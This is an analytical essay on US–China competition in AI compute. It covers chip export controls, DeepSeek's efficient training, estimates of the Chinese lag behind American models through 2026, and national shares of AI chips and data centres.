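The scaling laws reached Washington quickly, mainly through Ben Buchanan, a political scientist at CSET. In 2020, his CSET paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* gave officials a one-sentence definition of modern AI: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computer scientists were already familiar with this three-part division. Buchanan made his emphasis on compute clearer that summer in a shorter Foreign Affairs essay, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*. He wrote that China did well in data and algorithms, and that both received plenty of attention. Officials, in his view, treated compute as a boring commodity, although it could give one country leverage over another.

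Buchanan joined the Biden White House in 2021. In an interview recorded in late 2025, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he called Kaplan's paper the strongest technical signal of the time and said GPT-3 had convinced him and others about to enter the administration. They could not yet prove their view to colleagues, and it took them until October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, to get a policy through the government.

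The rules of 7 October 2022 required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, or the equipment for making advanced chips there. The chip rule covered only chips that exceeded two limits. The first was on speed, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and was set at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 does 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives almost 5,000. The second limit was on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together.

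Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower connections, and in 2023 the H800, a similar version of the H100. Both were legal because the rules restricted only chips that reached the thresholds for both computing speed and connection speed, and these chips reached only the first. In October 2023 the government dropped the connection threshold, so computing speed alone could trigger the licence requirement. It added a measure of speed per square millimetre of chip, which prevented buyers from making up the difference with many small chips, and extended the licence requirement to some 40 more countries to hinder resale. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have used the 2023 measure from the start. He would also have acted earlier on the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and might have banned all exports of chipmaking equipment instead of negotiating with the Dutch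 and Japanese governments. The interviewer pointed out that sales of the equipment to China had doubled after the controls began.

Officials justified the controls partly by scaling, but also because the same chips are useful for nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Buchanan said a lead in compute "buys us time", but did not claim it would be enough. He compared the United States with Britain and France, which invented the tank but left it to Germany to work out how to use it. His position was close to Ding's, although he was one of the people most responsible for a policy focused on chips.

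Officials chose compute partly because chips are easier to control than know-how, as Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* for CNAS, an American think tank. But in 2024 American newspapers reported a growing black market in China for smuggled chips, and TIME repeated an estimate that it had supplied many millions of dollars' worth.

### Compute North and Compute South

While American officials were deciding who could buy AI chips, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins studied which countries already had them. For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), they checked the websites of three American cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) in October 2023. Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, and customers choose the region where their work will run. The researchers found 187 regions in 39 countries and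 territories and noted which Nvidia chips each one offered for hire. The V100 dates from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100 from 2023. Many regions offered more than one type.

| October 2023 | Regions with GPUs | Offering H100 | Offering A100 | Offering V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| China | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| 15 others with A100 or H100 | 36 | 1 | 21 | 29 |
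| 13 with V100 only | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| All other countries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers called the 17 places in the first three rows the Compute North, because they had chips fit for training large models. The 13 in the fourth row, whose chips were suited mainly to inference, were the Compute South, and the rest of the world was the Compute Desert. A government in the Compute North could, for example, require a developer to pass an audit before training a model in a local data centre. A government in the Compute South could influence only which models ran there, and one in the Desert could do neither. Every low-income and lower-middle-income country was in the Desert except India, which was in the North.

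These categories describe hosting, which is only one part of holding compute. Taiwan fell into the Compute South because it had a single region with V100s, although its factories make Nvidia's best chips. Saudi Arabia and Brazil each had one GPU region, owned by a foreign company. The study also counted regions rather than chips, which put China ahead of the United States, 27 to 22. None of the ten experts interviewed would or could say how many chips any region had, though they generally agreed that American regions had more of each type.

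The census left out Google's own chips and every private data centre. Leaving out private data centres weakens the researchers' conclusion that the export controls appeared to have worked, which they based on the fact that no Chinese cloud region offered an H100, H800 or A800. Chinese companies had bought H800s for their own data centres while the sale was legal, and DeepSeek later used H800s to train the model that made it famous.

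Export controls explain China's position, but Brazil and Poland were free to buy H100s and had none in these clouds. The researchers suggest that new chips may reach the American market first, in which case the gap should close with time. They also suggest that the gap may last. The first companies to train large models were American, so cloud providers put their best chips in the United States, and developers elsewhere could send their training work there with little disadvantage. Inference has to run closer to users because they notice delays, which would explain why older chips were spread more evenly. A census taken on one date can't show which explanation is right. Lehdonvirta said in an article carried by the NZ Herald that producers of compute might gain the kind of influence that oil producers have had.

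The Biden administration tried to use that influence in its last week. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published on 13 January 2025, extended controls from China and other rivals to almost every country. In CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a podcast from another Washington think tank, Gregory Allen called it the administration's biggest step on AI and geopolitics since October 2022. Eighteen allies and partners could still buy freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost nothing. About 120 others faced a national limit for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s each. Stargate's site in Abilene was running twice as many chips by the end of 2025, and those were newer and faster. Companies could exceed the limits if they met security conditions and kept most of their chips in the United States and allied countries.

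The exemptions closely matched the 2023 map. Of the 15 members of the Compute North other than the United States and China, 11 were on the list of 18 exempt countries. Of the 13 members of the Compute South, only Taiwan was. Switzerland, Poland, Israel and India all faced limits. Egan, who favours a strong American lead, thought such a restrictive approach risked driving partners to other suppliers. Sweden had responded to American controls on computers in 1948 by building its own from a published design, but a published design would not be enough to make an H100. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

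## DeepSeek and what good algorithms can do with fewer chips, 2025–2026

While American officials were finishing their rule to ration AI chips, DeepSeek, a small Chinese company owned by a hedge fund, released two models that made many people doubt rationing would work. V3 came out in the last week of December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Both came close to the best American models of the time, and anyone could download them. DeepSeek had trained V3 on a chip that Nvidia could no longer legally sell to China.

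### How DeepSeek trained V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives unusually exact figures for the computing used to train the model. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, for 2.788 million GPU-hours. Nearly all of that went to the main training run, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text over about 54 days. The report assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which puts the total cost at $5.576 million.

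V3 saves compute mainly by leaving most of itself idle. It has 671 billion parameters, largely divided among many "experts", and a routing step picks a few experts for each token, so only 37 billion parameters do any work at a time. The usual estimate of training compute, six times parameters times tokens, then gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Using all 671 billion parameters would have taken 18 times as many operations. The saving for a model of equal quality is much smaller, because a model that uses all its parameters learns more from each token. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats this design, called a mixture of experts, as equivalent to using about twice the compute. A well-known fault of the design is that the router may send most tokens to a few experts, so the rest learn little. Developers usually correct this with a penalty during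 training, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. DeepSeek instead lowered the chance of selection for overused experts and raised it for underused ones after every training step.

Other savings came from working around the hardware's limits. V3's experts are spread across chips that must constantly exchange data, which the H800 does slowly. DeepSeek's engineers had the chips calculate while they exchanged data, so they rarely had to wait. They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where developers normally used 16 bits, which saved memory and time. They also compressed the data that a transformer stores about every earlier token of a conversation, which made V3 cheaper to run.

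Some people doubted DeepSeek's figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked them against standard scaling formulas, which predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. V3 followed the scaling laws, and it was cheap to train because its engineers combined known ideas well.

### The $5.6 million and the stock market

The $5.6 million figure covers only one successful training run of V3. According to DeepSeek's report, it excludes earlier research and test runs on designs and data. DeepSeek had already tried out V3's main ideas in its previous model, V2, so much of the cost of finding them came earlier. Mynavi News' *中国AIは本当にOpenAIに追いついたのか？* (2026), a Japanese survey of the Chinese models, adds that the figure does not show what DeepSeek paid, because it is based on an assumed rental price. The figure also excludes R1.

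Investors took little notice of the figure for a month. Then R1 appeared, DeepSeek's free app topped Apple's American download chart, and on Monday 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Investors feared that if good models needed so few chips, Nvidia would sell fewer of them. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, responded by citing Jevons, who had argued in *The Coal Question* that more efficient engines made Britain burn more coal. Microsoft stood to gain if the same was true of AI, but Nvidia's shares recovered the loss by the end of June.

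Many commentators compared DeepSeek's training run with the entire budgets of American companies. The difference between individual training runs is smaller but still large. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, though Llama was no better. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about six times as many as V3, but GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier. If better methods halve the compute needed every 8.4 months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer in December 2024 should have been able to match GPT-4 with between a fifth and a sixth of its compute. DeepSeek did somewhat better than that, since V3 was clearly the stronger model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 was an expected point on a curve of falling costs. He favoured tighter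 export controls, but these figures mostly support his argument about V3.

R1 showed that better methods can also improve a model after its main training. DeepSeek built R1 by having V3 work through mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a computer can check, and rewarding it for correct answers. OpenAI had used this method, called reinforcement learning, to build o1, the first well-known model that reasons at length before answering. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Other Chinese companies followed at little cost. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that the same stage of training for MiniMax-M1 took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $0.53 million.

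Epoch AI also rates models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table lists some scores beside Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Several of these estimates are uncertain, and Epoch AI labels those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

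| Model | Country | Date | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | China | March 2025 | 3.4 | 137 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | China | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140 |
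| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

Compute explains little of the difference in scores between companies. Elon Musk's company xAI used about a hundred times as much compute on Grok 3 as DeepSeek used on V3, and Grok 3 scored only two points higher. OpenAI beat Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of the compute. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss with almost the same compute. These results suggest that the best Chinese developers had good methods in 2025. But GPT-5 had the highest score in the table, and it used more than ten times as much compute as any Chinese model there.

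### The gap through 2026

By Epoch AI's index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored almost exactly the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had eight months earlier.

Chinese companies then released strong models every few weeks. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, called it the most capable Chinese model so far and put it about eight months behind the American leaders. But on five of seven benchmarks it cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. Britain's AI Security Institute then estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according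 to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July and beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in a test of front-end coding (building web pages and apps). Axios responded with *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. K3 failed in all 41 attempts to turn a known software flaw into full control of a program, whereas the best American models succeeded 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the American models 28.5. K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July but slipped to ninth by September as American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As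 world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Moonshot had also stopped holding down the size of its models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as V3. Anyone may download it, but the nonprofit Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Publishing a model of that size mainly helps those who already have chips.

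Estimates of the gap from autumn 2026 range widely. In September, Mozilla put open-weight models 4.4 months behind, judging by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash that month, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, 81.1 against 83.4. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the gap might have grown to as much as nine months. On the index where K3 had come third, Claude Fable 5.2 now scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though part of that difference came from a change in the index's tests.

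Percentage gaps between models can be especially misleading. In April, Stanford University's AI Index reported that the best Chinese model was only 2.7 percent behind the best American one (Caixin Global, 2026), while CAISI measured a gap of eight months that same spring. When both models score near the top of a test, a few points can represent a long period of progress.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes a problem with measuring lags in months. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly, and the measured lag depends on whether the analyst compares it with the next American model above it, the next one below, or a smooth line through all of them. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 open-weight models trailed the closed leaders by an average of eight points, or four months. At 14 points a year, eight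 points would be seven months, so either the leaders have been improving faster than that in 2026, or the way of counting matters nearly as much as the gap itself. A lag of four to nine months is a fair summary.

### Is the delay as long as the chips predict?

Suppose two countries use the same methods and one has a tenth of the other's chips. It then has a tenth of the effective compute (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), and must double it log₂ 10 = 3.3 times to get where the other country is today. If both countries' chips and methods keep improving at the same pace, the delay is:

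delay = log₂ (ratio of chips) × time in which effective compute doubles

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, doubling every 5.9 months. Ho and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 8.4 months for methods. Adding the two growth rates gives a doubling time for effective compute of 1 / (1/5.9 + 1/8.4) = 3.5 months. The predicted delay is therefore 3.3 doublings × 3.5 months, about 11.5 months. The table gives the same calculation for both ends of Ho and colleagues' range and for methods that never improve.

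| Methods double effective compute every | Chips and methods together double it every | Delay with a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 2.6 months | 8.5 months |
| 8.4 months | 3.5 months | 11.5 months |
| 14.3 months | 4.2 months | 14 months |
| never | 5.9 months | 20 months |

The average observed delay, seven months, is shorter than every figure in the last column. At the best estimate for methods, a seven-month delay would correspond to about a fourfold difference in effective compute, rather than a tenfold one. Both growth rates are estimates from 2024, and the one for methods leaves out reinforcement learning, so methods may be improving faster now. For faster progress in methods alone to explain the seven-month delay, methods would have to double effective compute about every 3.3 months, which is faster than even the top of Ho and colleagues' range.

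The estimate of a tenth may also be too low. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10, a ratio of about seven, which shortens the predicted delay to ten months. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips were roughly a third of China's total by the end of 2025. If the 10 percent leaves them out, the ratio is nearer five and the delay about eight months, close to what analysts observe. Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, which counts of chips inside China leave out. After the American government tightened its rules on such rentals in 2026, Z.ai reportedly postponed releases.

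Developers can also concentrate their chips on a few projects. V3 needed only 2,048 chips for two months, a tiny part of China's stock, so even a country with far fewer chips than its rival has enough for such a run. But there is little sign that chips are being concentrated across the country. Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 Chinese language models competing in a price war. A chip shortage probably hurts the final training run less than the work around it, such as experiments and serving customers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

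Open publication clearly helped Chinese developers. The transformer and the Chinchilla result were public, and DeepSeek published its own methods, which Moonshot followed closely when it designed Kimi K2. Publication helps less when developers choose not to use the methods. A group of Swiss public institutions trained Apertus, an open model released in September 2025, on about as much text as DeepSeek used for V3. The group kept to a conventional design, in which all 70 billion parameters work on every token, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists the training at about 6 million GPU-hours on the H200, a better chip than DeepSeek had.

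American officials emphasise copying. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, so the model learns things its developer did not have to work out. The technique is ordinary, and DeepSeek used it to pass R1's reasoning on to V3. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation, The Korea Times reported. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they depend on it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation could explain why K3 did well on some tasks and badly at hacking. That is plausible, but the difference could also come from what the company chose to train for. Distillation can help a developer catch up but not take the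 lead, because the stronger model has to exist first.

American companies made distillation harder in the autumn of 2026, at about the same time as officials tightened the rules on rentals. If the gap did widen, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it, or whether American companies released better models.

The choice of benchmark could change the estimated gap by several months in either direction. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* observes that many companies, not only Chinese ones, buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, and that these scores directly affect Z.ai's share price. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of tests for all periods, because each benchmark reflects what mattered when it was written. They also think GLM-5.3 and K3 can do much of the paid coding work that made Anthropic's fortune, which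 R1 could not. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind in hacking.

Uncertainty about chips could by itself account for most of the difference between prediction and observation, so the figures don't show how much copying contributed. They do show that a large shortage of chips has so far set China back by months rather than years. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American debate nonetheless treats China as always about to win. She points out that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

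### Does finding better algorithms take many chips?

The calculation assumed that both countries gain equally from a better method. Whether they do depends on what kind of progress methods make. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates a model's capability to the compute C used to train it by a straight line:

capability = k × log C + b

New methods that raise b give every developer the same number of extra points, while methods that raise k give more to developers with more compute. Two countries with the same methods and a tenfold difference in compute are k × log 10 points apart, so the gap between them grows only if k rises.

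*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found in experiments that the largest gains grew with compute, which suggests that progress up to 2023 mostly raised k. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the previous leading design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Most of the other improvements tested were each worth less than a doubling of compute. The improvements also overlapped, so a model with all of them, including the transformer, gained 7.9 times rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. All these figures come from models of at most 29 million parameters.

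The study measured how much a method helps at each scale, not how much compute it took to discover. Google's team trained the first transformers in a few days on eight GPUs, while finding Chinchilla's rule required training more than 400 models. A country with few chips could discover a method as important as the transformer, but competitors with more chips could then get more out of it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only as long as a developer has enough training compute to use them. With T for compute and A for the quality of the algorithms, it amounts to:

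capability = T × min(A, T)

If A is 5, a developer with 10 units of compute reaches 50, while one with 1 unit reaches 1 and gains nothing from the better algorithms. But the paper also gives a reason why the past may be a poor guide. Researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because their employers kept buying chips. Under a lasting shortage, they might look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do. DeepSeek's work on slow connections is an example of a shortage steering research, although V3 was not a small run by university standards.

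Researchers also need compute for experiments. Qian reports that Chinese laboratories, short of chips, give their staff less freedom to try new ideas, which makes it harder to recruit from the United States. She also quotes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the main training run's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute will fall from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent by late 2026, while the share used for work after that run will grow from 5 to 55 percent. The small amount of compute used for reinforcement learning in early 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to how much the leading laboratories use now.

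Good judgement about which experiments to run can replace some of this compute, and Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how much. They wrote eight research tasks, such as selecting training text or fine-tuning a model, and allowed 40 hours of computing on a single H100 for each attempt. An AI model or a human expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent, the same in every attempt, wrote the code, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. They recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. The measure is:

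compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed to reach a score / GPU-hours the model needed to reach it

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent range from 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

The quality of the final results, whatever the compute used, improved much more slowly, and the improvement did not speed up. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions, and it found none with a component new to the published literature. The experts' solutions had none either, so the tasks may have rewarded carefully recombining known components more than inventing new ones. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by roughly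 half, though four tasks are too few to be sure. Leading laboratories run thousands of chips in parallel on problems that rarely have a quick, clear score.

If the result did carry over, a multiplier of 2.3 would be worth 1.2 doublings of experimental compute, over a third of what a country with a tenth of its rival's chips lacks. That would help it catch up only if its rival lacked an equally good model, and the best ones are American. The model's judgement also uses compute, so a country short of chips would have to spend some of what it saved on the model's reasoning. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, chose better experiments the more it reasoned. Making it keep thinking while experiments ran raised its multiplier by an estimated 38 percent but also raised the cost by 53 percent.

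## Which countries hold the chips, 2025–2026

China's expected lag in AI depends on how many chips it has. Published estimates of its share of the world's AI compute in 2025 range from 5 to 15 percent, mostly because analysts counted different things.

### The size of the boom

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 2026 spending on compute at about $670 billion for America's biggest technology companies, or 2 percent of American GDP, and almost $1 trillion worldwide. In *United States vs China* (2026), the financial commentator Shayne Heffernan reports a higher Goldman Sachs projection of $764 billion for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent.

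American telecom companies invested a little under 1 percent of GDP a year during the fibre boom of 1996 to 2001, so the AI boom is more than twice as large relative to the economy. It looks smaller next to Britain's railways, whose capital stock equalled 30 percent of GDP by 1855 and mostly lasted for decades. Owners replace chips and servers, which make up about 80 percent of a data centre's cost, every three to six years. If American companies kept spending 2 percent of GDP a year and the equipment lasted five years, the equipment in use at any time would have cost at most 8 percent of a year's GDP (0.02 × 0.8 × 5). Like the telecom companies, they will have to borrow more. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected in June that the five companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

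According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months. In 2023 it grew sixfold. If sales had always grown 2.5-fold a year, 84 percent of all the capacity ever sold would be less than two years old, so a country that stopped buying would lose most of its share within a few years.

These figures are in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by the peak number of 8-bit operations on their specification sheets and leave out memory, software and the connections between chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page. The figures cover only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), and the range around most estimates spans a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's stock at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter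 of the world's, which implies a world total of about 20 million at the end of 2025.

### Four answers for China

| What the figure counts | Date | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known large clusters, by location | May 2025 | 14–15% |
| Computing power of chips, by owner | End of 2025 | just over 5% |
| Electric power of chips, by owner | Early 2026 | about 11% |
| Chips that ended up in each country since 2022 | October 2026 | about 10% |

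The lowest figure comes from the Owners Explorer, which uses company accounts and analysts' estimates to work out who bought the chips. Chinese companies had bought about a million H100-equivalents, and their share had been falling. The count excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate, 660,000, would by itself raise China's share to about 8 percent.

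Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project on Europe's future in AI, starts from the same ownership data but measures chips by the electricity they draw. Measuring this way more than doubles China's share, to 11.5 percent, because its chips need more power for the same work. Comparing the two shares suggests that Chinese-owned chips do about 40 percent as many calculations per watt as everyone else's. Europe 2031 uses gigawatts because governments must plan power grids, and acknowledges that this overstates China's position.

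The figure for clusters is the oldest and least reliable. The United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the large clusters known to Epoch AI in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using the same data, warn that the Chinese count includes only verified systems and is a lower bound. But American companies also have undisclosed sites, so the Chinese share could be too high or too low.

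The fourth figure combines customs records with China's own production, and is the best guide to what is physically in the country. Chinese companies can use more chips than that. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rentals abroad, and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague's separate estimate, based on the compute needed to train and run China's models, was almost the same. Some of that agreement must be luck, since ChinaTalk claims to be right only to within an order of magnitude. By October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, including about 1 million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute expected 8.8 million in 2027.

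The choice of measure affects policy. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* recounts that in December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed keeping China's total AI compute below 10 percent of America's. China was under that limit by ownership, with about 7 percent of what the five largest American companies alone held, but already over it by the customs count, with 14 percent of the American total.

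Counts of chips already delivered do not support rankings that put the United Arab Emirates second in the world, ahead of China. In the customs estimate, the United States has 72 percent, China 10 percent and all other countries 18 percent, so the UAE would need more than half of that 18 percent to pass China. The rankings appear to include planned sites. Europe 2031 lists 5 gigawatts of announced projects in the UAE and puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, of which China would have about 3.5. Adding the Emirati plans to existing capacity would therefore move the UAE past China. Lists of planned sites also tend to miss Chinese ones. The Federal Reserve's staff, for example, left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they knew too little about its projects.

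Europe's share is about 5 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. South Korea, which makes much of the memory in the world's AI chips, had no major publicly known cluster of its own.

### Inside one Chinese data centre

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, according to an estimate Epoch AI published in November 2026, based largely on satellite photographs. Analysts counted and measured the cooling equipment on each building to work out how much heat it could remove, and from that how much electricity the chips inside could use. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that they checked the result against the site's electrical substation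 and backup generators. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate how many of each chip the site holds.

In August 2026, Huawei's Horinger data centre had 81,000 H100-equivalents, used 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page. It had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It was also smaller than the American record of two years earlier, set by the first Colossus, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The American record has since doubled every seven months, while Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

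The first building was running 20 months after workers began clearing the land in October 2023, so construction was not especially slow. Xataka concludes that China is short of chips rather than electricity. The projections are consistent with this, since they assume that only about 76 percent of the racks hold equipment, based on a reported figure for the area.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute in one laboratory. CSIS thinks China has enough chips to match training runs on about 100,000 GPUs, and perhaps on clusters several times larger, but expects that training a leading model will take millions of GPUs by 2030. If Horinger is typical, China has had trouble putting even 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place. Other companies may have larger sites, and some rent compute abroad, so one data centre isn't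 enough to show how much compute a Chinese laboratory can concentrate.

### Who leads at each layer

China has gained the most ground in chip design. Until 2023 Nvidia met about 90 percent of Chinese demand for AI chips, but analysts expect Chinese makers to supply about 80 percent in 2026, according to tportal's *Kina pokušava sustići SAD u presudnoj utrci, no ključ drži*, a Croatian summary of an article in The Economist. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips to match Nvidia's best systems, but uses about four times as much electricity. Outside China, American designs have almost no competition. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. That is about twice the computing power all Chinese companies owned at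 the end of 2025.

China's larger difficulty is making the chips, beginning with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and it does not ship them to China. Chinese factories can still buy some older machines, and ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. A Chinese-made machine of an older type, announced in 2023, is not yet in use.

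According to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, TSMC makes about 90 percent of leading-edge AI chips and China's SMIC about 1 percent. SMIC also lacks the best machines, so many of its chips are defective. Heffernan cites a CNAS estimate that only 26 percent of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC, so SMIC would have to make about three and a half times as many chips to get the same number of working ones.

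China makes many ordinary chips. In the spring of 2026 Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, argued that China already had enough compute for the best AI because it produced 60 percent or more of the world's "mainstream" chips. ChinaTalk replied that these chips run washing machines, car engines and industrial motors, and contribute nothing to training a language model. Like Soviet steel tonnage, the 60 percent figure measures how much was produced, not whether it suits the purpose.

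An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea dominate this market, and Epoch AI considers memory the main limit on Huawei's production. Epoch forecasts that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output would fall relative to Nvidia's, from just under 4 percent in 2026 to about 1 percent in 2028. Smuggling in ten times its domestic supply would raise that to only 11 percent.

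The forecast depends on how fast China's own memory makers improve. The lead in memory has shifted before, when South Korea overtook Japan in the 1990s. The Chinese company CXMT had 9.5 percent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Heffernan reports, and has begun making a recent type of high-bandwidth memory on a small scale.

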